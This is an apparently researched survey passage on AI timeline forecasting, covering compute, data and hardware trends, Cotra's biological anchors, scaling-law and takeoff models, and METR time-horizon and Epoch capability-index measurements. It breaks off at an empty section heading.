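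The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the main result depends on extrapolating the curves by four orders of magnitude. The difference might also be smaller if LSTMs were tuned as carefully as Transformers have been. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg equate that change with a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Ho thinks scale dependence is part of the explanation but probably not all of it, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

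If the finding is even partly right, forecasters cannot treat compute and algorithms as independent. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year while compute grows fivefold. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. On a logarithmic scale, that would reduce efficiency growth to √3, or about 1.7-fold, a year. Over five years with no growth in compute, a model that treats the two as independent still gives a 243-fold gain in efficiency, but the slower rate gives only about 16-fold. A shortage of chips or power would therefore slow AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that it would make good ideas harder to recognise, because some of them look unimpressive in small tests.

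### Data

Training data can be counted in tokens, but its quality is hard to measure. Under Chinchilla scaling, developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, so each grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year. Many use far more text than Chinchilla scaling prescribes, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. A model with 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters uses ten times as many tokens for the same training compute.

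The public internet cannot supply this indefinitely. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. The paper projected that language models would use it all between 2026 and 2032, or earlier with the heavy use of text just described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and says models already train on nearly that much.

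Developers have got around the shortage partly by choosing text better. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on various combinations of public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but using both together gave only about a 15-fold improvement, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues had found a similar shortfall when they combined improvements.

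Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may therefore be better data. This weakens the case for extrapolating it, because most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve the selection. The result may not hold for frontier models, though. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while very large ones may learn more from a bigger, messier dataset.

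Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could extend the supply of training data. It works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. A model attempts many problems, a program marks the results, and the developer trains the next version on the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of checking to reward a model directly. Recent reasoning models learned from millions of self-generated chains of reasoning. The gains are smaller in ordinary pre-training, where Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data.

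Forethought, a research organisation, thinks a lack of good text slowed AI down in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it. It expects the next shortages to be of particular kinds of data. There are plenty of examples of code but few of good research judgement, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly to other tasks. Developers therefore pay experts to demonstrate their work and build practice environments for one task after another. Forethought expects improvement to get harder once the data is as good as the best humans can make it, because there will be no better human work to copy. It does not expect progress to stop, because a problem can be easier to set and check than to solve.

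The date when public text runs out is a poor guide to when AI progress will stall, because developers now use money, expert labour and compute to produce new data. The supply of data therefore depends more on these other inputs.

### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that level in early 2029, and if it grew fourfold a year, in late 2029. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second. According to The Decoder, the study estimated that a single site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) for such a run and a network of distant sites 2 to 45 GW. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still concluded that all the main trends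 could continue until 2030. Epoch AI considered the most likely causes of a break to be investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over research.

Power has not yet stopped the growth in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Together, these trends imply that computing capacity grows about 3.2-fold a year, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months. The current record-holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

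Construction time may slow the growth of the largest AI data centers. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but a gigawatt site takes about two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that larger projects will take longer still, and estimated four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, as Epoch AI's dashboard projects that Hyperion will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. But if the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then. The single-site trend will therefore slow unless another site overtakes Hyperion, although companies can also spread training over several sites.

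Chip supply is tight, and the market researcher Omdia expects shortages of fast memory, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity to last until at least 2027, Power Systems Design reported in July 2026. Enverus, an energy-analysis firm, forecasts that annual production of AI chips, measured by the power they draw, will rise from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030 (range 18 to 35 GW). The central forecast implies growth of 54% a year. If efficiency also improves by 40% a year, new computing capacity would grow about 2.2-fold annually, slightly less than the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales that Epoch AI measures today.

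The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies started with a combined 20% and these growth rates continued for them and the world, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

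To keep compute growing fourfold a year beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI suggests starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world economy now produces. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Without that speedup, it still does not expect progress to stop, since companies that spend a constant amount add to their stock of chips and buy better ones each year.

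### How long effective compute can keep growing

Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles about every three months. Estimates of this growth range from 6.4-fold to 36-fold a year. The low estimate combines fourfold growth in compute with 1.6-fold growth in efficiency, and the high estimate assumes sixfold growth in both. The 1.6-fold figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and applies when data and model size stay fixed. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would take nearly four years at the low rate, two and a half at 15-fold, and less than two at the high rate. These rates don't show how much effective compute human-level AI would need.

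Genewein and colleagues deliberately choose a lower figure. They multiply 1.5 for chip performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, and round this down to ten. Their result is below 15 partly because they are estimating the growth of all the world's AI compute, not of the largest training run. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI system that companies can run today, they could run more copies than there are people.

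The paper also estimates that if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still make a fixed piece of AI work at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Much of today's AI ability would become cheap even if the most advanced models stopped improving. Users would save much less if the most useful work always needed the newest and largest models, which the paper acknowledges is possible.

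The tenfold estimate is conservative about algorithms but not clearly so about hardware. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the report's own factors imply 3.75-fold growth. Combining the newer figure with threefold algorithmic gains gives just under eightfold growth.

A forecast that covers 20 years cannot simply repeat the tenfold rate. Investment that starts at $1 trillion a year and grows 2.5-fold annually reaches a tenth of today's world output in about two and a half years and all of it in about five. Suppose, generously, that tenfold growth lasts until the end of 2031 and investment then stays flat. The result depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too:

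| Growth from the end of 2026 | Effective compute at the end of 2046, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year throughout | 10²⁰ |
| Tenfold for five years, then fourfold | 10¹⁴ |
| Tenfold for five years, then 2.6-fold, because algorithms improve at √3 a year | 2 × 10¹¹ |

In the last case, five of the eleven orders of magnitude come in the first five years. A forecaster who expects AGI to arrive through more effective compute should therefore put an unusually large share of the probability before the early 2030s, and a lower probability on each year after that. AI could break this pattern by making the economy or AI research grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they note that such growth normally flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where the flattening would begin.

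## Estimates of the compute that human-level AI needs

To turn a growth rate for effective compute into a date, forecasters also need to know how much effective compute human-level AI needs. Nobody has built such a system, so they have to estimate the amount indirectly. The best-known attempt, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), starts from the human brain. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had in mind a single model that, running in many copies, would make the economy grow ten times as fast.

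### From the brain to a training requirement

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Artificial neural networks may be less efficient than brains, so she allows the model ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. If the model had the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

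To get from the size of the model to the cost of training it, Cotra uses the formula

*C* = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α).

Here *F* is the computation per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of data points the model must learn from, which Cotra estimates from earlier networks as about 1,700 × *P*^0.8. *H* is the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years for one that learns to run a company.

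With a horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the central values give 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a range for each input and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggests a long horizon. But human trainers can reward a good step long before its results are known, and some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. Cotra therefore used three versions of this anchor, with median horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

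Three other anchors count something different:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI learns much more slowly than children do. GPT-3 had read about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text.
- **Genome.** The model runs on as much compute as in the neural network anchors but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each data point lasts years.
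- **Evolution.** Cotra took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed 10²¹ of them alive at any time. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra doubted all three. If the lifetime anchor were right, $30 million to $1 billion would probably have been enough to train a transformative model already, and many companies could have afforded that. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and discounted values up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP. She tested the genome anchor on mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost about $2 million to train, but nobody had trained one.

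According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the final mixture gives the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

### From the requirement to a date

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit. The resulting model gave an 8% chance that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

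Under the nine-hour anchor, the largest training run would first meet the compute requirement in 2043. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, the requirement would have fallen from 3 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10³³ FLOP by 2025, still 13 million times the largest run she expected by then. Her three trends together shrink this gap 2.6-fold a year, which would close it in 17 years, but her limits on spending and algorithmic progress add nearly two more.

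Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes the rates that Epoch AI has since measured. Compute has grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or about 10.7-fold together. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, and five and a half years of threefold efficiency gains had by then cut the requirement to about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP. The remaining gap is a factor of 140,000, which takes five years to close at the combined rate, so the same anchor now gives 2030.

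| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Crossed at Cotra's rates | Crossed at observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2027 | 2024 |
| Neural network, 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 2035 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2042 | 2029 |
| Neural network, nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2043 | 2030 |
| Neural network, one year | 10³⁸ | 2062 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2077 | 2036 |

Once developers cross an anchor's median, transformative AI becomes more likely than not if that anchor is right, though it may not arrive that year. The last two dates in the right-hand column are too early, because investment cannot keep growing at its present rate far into the 2030s. Developers passed the lifetime median around 2024, and no transformative AI followed, which is some evidence against that anchor. They should reach the 32-second median in early 2027.

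Slower growth has just as large an effect in the other direction. In 2022, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, who had top records in earlier contests, about several of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. Using their forecasts in Cotra's model, with her compute requirements unchanged, moves the median to about 2090. Some of these forecasts soon proved wrong. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Epoch AI's estimates had already exceeded that by 2023.

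Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, with a 15% chance by 2030. Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do nearly all remote work, including science. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. AI research also seemed easier to learn from short tasks, which made the anchors with lower compute estimates more plausible. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

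### Why the 2020 forecast was late

Scott Alexander's early 2026 retrospective credits Cotra with getting the hard parts right. AI improved mainly through compute, and spending boomed roughly as she predicted. She expected 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, which is very close to Grok 4's total, but the match is partly due to errors that cancelled out, since her figure for compute per dollar was too low.

Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured 200%. Her main source was the study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can't yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark. Alexander thinks she should have assumed a faster rate, since image recognition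 was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress matters as much as the rate, though the retrospective doesn't discuss it. For the nine-hour anchor, she allowed algorithms to cut the compute requirement by at most a factor of a thousand by 2100. At threefold a year, developers reach that limit in 2026. If the limit stays in the model, correcting the rate alone doesn't change the crossing date, because affordable compute still has to grow to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which takes until 2043. Without the limit, the faster rate brings the crossing forward to 2032, even with her own figures for prices and spending. A forecaster who accepts the 2032 date therefore also assumes that efficiency gains will continue well past a thousandfold, and that gains measured on today's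 models apply equally to training a transformative one.

Alexander also thinks the choice of anchors turned out not to matter much, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He considers the seconds-long horizon already refuted, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. But this argument is about the length of task a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model gets useful feedback in training. As Cotra pointed out, a model trained on short tasks may still learn to do long ones, so success on short tasks doesn't show which training horizon is enough.

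The forecast was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed the cause by 2022. Cotra used a wide distribution for the training requirement but single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. If she had used ranges for those as well, the model would have put more probability on very early and very late dates. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which reworked the model with different inputs and weights, found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period.

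### Whether brains are evidence about algorithms

An older objection is that we cannot infer the algorithms that intelligence needs from the brain's computing power. Someone who knew in 1900 how much power a bird uses could not have worked out when people would fly. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors for this kind of reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could in 1920.

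Cotra accounts for this by estimating how much compute would be enough with 2020 methods, given two to five years to work out the details. If researchers find better algorithms, they will need less. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore widens her distribution and adds the 10% chance that no anchor is enough, but compute is still informative. She also thought the model probably gave too little probability to later dates in the century, because by then researchers would have had time to find other routes. She focused on compute partly because many of the methods behind deep learning had existed for decades and only became competitive once researchers had enough computing power.

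The evolution anchor matters most for this reply because developers could in principle repeat evolution's search if all else fails, so 10⁴¹ FLOP should be close to an upper limit. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, values the method mainly for limits of this kind. But Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, warns that the estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. It covers only what happened inside nervous systems. Cotra admits that for the simplest ancestors, simulating their DNA might take more compute than simulating their neurons, and a real repeat would also have to simulate enough of the environment to determine which animals survive.

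So far, Cotra has been closer to right than Yudkowsky about the need for a new paradigm. Alexander counts only one important change of direction since 2020, the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and does not think it big enough to be a new paradigm. But Yudkowsky also argued that the 2050s were too late a forecast whether or not deep learning would take that long. If it would, researchers would probably find something faster first, and if it wouldn't, AI would come earlier anyway. Most forecasters now agree that the 2050s are too late.

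The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model in Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that its result depended on one or two rough guesses. He was wrong that cheaper computing was the weak point, but one of the guesses he picked out was algorithmic progress. A commenter on the report considered it a strength that users can change such guesses. People who think data is the real bottleneck can enter a higher compute requirement and have it fall as fast as they expect data collection to improve. The framework then shows what their beliefs imply, but it can't be used to check whether the requirement is right.

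### Deriving a requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, starts from a language model's loss rather than from the brain. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of human text. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training compute grows, towards a floor set by how unpredictable human writing is. The gap between the loss and this floor is also the average evidence that each token of a human text gives an ideal judge that a person, rather than the model, wrote the text.

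In the scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP leaves a gap of about 0.17 nats per token. The judge needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence to go from even odds to 99% confidence, and so could tell human writing from the model's after about 27 tokens. If a better model could prevent the judge from telling them apart for the length of a whole scientific paper, it could presumably also do the thinking needed to write one. The compute a model needs therefore depends on the length of text that the job requires.

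Longer texts require far more compute because the gap shrinks only in proportion to *C*^(−0.154). Making the gap ten times smaller, and so the text ten times longer, takes about three million times as much compute. Real readers are much worse than an ideal judge. If they need ten times as much text to reach the same confidence, the compute required for a given length falls by the same factor. Uncertainty about human readers can therefore change the estimate as much as the choice between several of Cotra's anchors.

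Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as something like an upper bound, because a model can do useful work without imitating people perfectly. But the bound assumes that a model able to imitate people's writing can also do their work. Much of what scientists do never appears in their papers, and a text can pass for human while containing a bad idea. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, and a scaling law for predicting text does not cover the skills models gain this way.

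### Adding partly automated research

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on progress until it is transformative. In 2023 Davidson published a model of AI takeoff without this assumption. It includes a compute requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks and a lower one for AI that can do only some of them. In this model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms as effective compute grows. Faster research raises effective compute further, and successful products attract more investment.

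Tasks that AI cannot do still limit the speed of research. Suppose AI does half of all research tasks at no cost, and people move to the other half, which is also essential. Research then goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the tasks, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so the result depends heavily on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. In Davidson's equations, plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, and new ideas get harder to find as research advances.

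According to Astral Codex Ten, adding the feedback from AI speeding up research moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measured growth rates and got 2030. AI had barely begun to speed up research by then, so the ordinary growth rates explain the shift from 2043 to 2030 better than the feedback does.

Forecasters who nearly agree on how much compute transformative AI needs can still disagree widely about when it will arrive. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* centres the requirement on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. A commenter pointed out that an aggressive version of Davidson's model, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, gives about 28%, and a median of 2033 for full automation. At recent growth rates, compute increases tenfold in about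 a year, so the different requirements can't explain much of that difference. The rest must come from different expectations about investment, research and the width of the distribution, and perhaps from different definitions of "transformative".

Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, goes further in modelling the economy. As in Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. Davidson sets rules for how fast investment grows, but GATE calculates how much a forward-looking investor would want to spend, given the expected gains from automation and the cost of building factories and data centres quickly. Because full automation would be worth so much, the calculated investment is far higher than what companies actually spend. Investors may be too cautious, or they may doubt the payoff or see obstacles that GATE leaves out.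 Users still have to enter the amount of effective compute that full automation needs, so any date from GATE is no more reliable than that estimate.

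## Trends in what AI systems can do

Forecasters can also extrapolate from what AI systems can do, by measuring how hard a task the best models can complete and how fast that level is rising. This avoids having to guess how much compute human-level AI needs, but it requires a scale of difficulty that reaches from today's models to AGI. The most widely used scale is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

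### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a day. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, it is four hours. Each model then attempts every task six times.

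Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes this decline by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At *p* = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

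The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 5.5, which implies a logistic slope (β) of about 0.57. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%, and it had a 36% chance of completing a task of about four and a half hours.

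Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, instead of being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. A person who already knows the code would often be much faster.

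### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, METR reported that the best model had a horizon of about an hour and that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

Progress then sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The new tasks account for part of the speed-up, because the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. With the new set, the estimated horizon was 55% longer for GPT-5 and 57% shorter for a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which made the trend line steeper.

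Soon the new tasks were also becoming too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that the best models could already do most of them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

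The update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. On the tasks with checkable answers, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

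Forecasters should not calculate growth from figures that come from different sets of tasks. A rise in the time horizon from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, but the earlier figure was so uncertain that its range included 27. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. By March she thought this much too low, but it now looks close on METR's harder tasks.

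### How far away longer tasks are

Full-time work is about 167 hours a month, or 2,000 hours a year. A 27-hour horizon would have to double 2.6 times to reach a work-month (log₂(167/27)) and 6.2 times to reach a work-year (log₂(2,000/27)).

| Horizon | Doublings needed | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
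| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reworking of METR's analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. That error is 1.2 doublings and would move the dates in the table by about four months at the current rate and eight at the old one.

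ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would affect the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's line shows.

METR will find it hard to check the extrapolation as horizons grow. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task takes a working year, and METR has typically used about four attempts per task. Forecasts of a work-year horizon therefore go well beyond what researchers are likely to measure this way.

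### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but it made almost no difference between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needed a much smaller improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, in the range where a longer horizon required little improvement.

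The growth in ability is still real. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's. METR's trend line therefore seems to track some general ability quite closely, but the number of hours assigned to each point is doubtful.

That doubt matters most for extrapolation, because the projections in the table above depend on difficulty continuing to rise with length as it has so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect that. If a month-long project is mostly a chain of day-long pieces, models that can do the pieces may soon do the whole project, and horizons will then rise very quickly. If it requires skills that day-long tasks don't test, such as noticing after two weeks that the plan was wrong, growth could slow sharply.

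Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. We therefore can't say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", because the answer depends on the scale. This is a good reason to distrust claims about how big a leap a new model is. It is a smaller problem for forecasts, because a regular trend on any scale can predict when models will reach a given point on it, although the forecaster still has to know which point matters.

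### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index does without human time and combines the results of many benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years. Old models score near zero on a hard mathematics test and new ones get nearly everything right on an easy test of common sense, so neither test shows how far AI has come. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method that joins them. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

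score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) scores 50%. With a slope (*a*) of 2, a model 0.55 units above the difficulty scores 75%. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Overlaps between benchmarks let researchers compare AI models that never took the same test. Suppose GPT-4 took an easy test along with an older model and a hard test along with a newer one. GPT-4's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so researchers can use them to compare the older and newer models.

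On the study's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). In the fitted formula, a year's gain of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. This agrees with METR's recent results, but the support is only partly independent because the study fitted the formula to METR's horizons.

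Like any single number, the index hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Companies also rate their own models, as Anthropic does with an internal index.

### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested whether progress had sped up, by fitting two connected straight lines to the frontier scores. The fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after, a 1.95-fold increase, which is just short of the paper's twofold threshold for an acceleration. The test is also prone to false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

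The result alone would be weak evidence, but growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor at about the same time. Epoch AI later found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Its analysis could easily have missed a change on WeirdML, though, because only about a year of those results came from before the first reasoning models.

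Reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks with checkable answers, is the most likely cause of the faster trend. If it is the cause, the trend may not apply to other kinds of work. The trend also may not last, because developers got part of the gain by raising reinforcement learning's share of compute from a low level, and they can't keep raising it once it takes up most of the budget. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that this limit had not slowed progress much by November 2026.

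### From test tasks to real work

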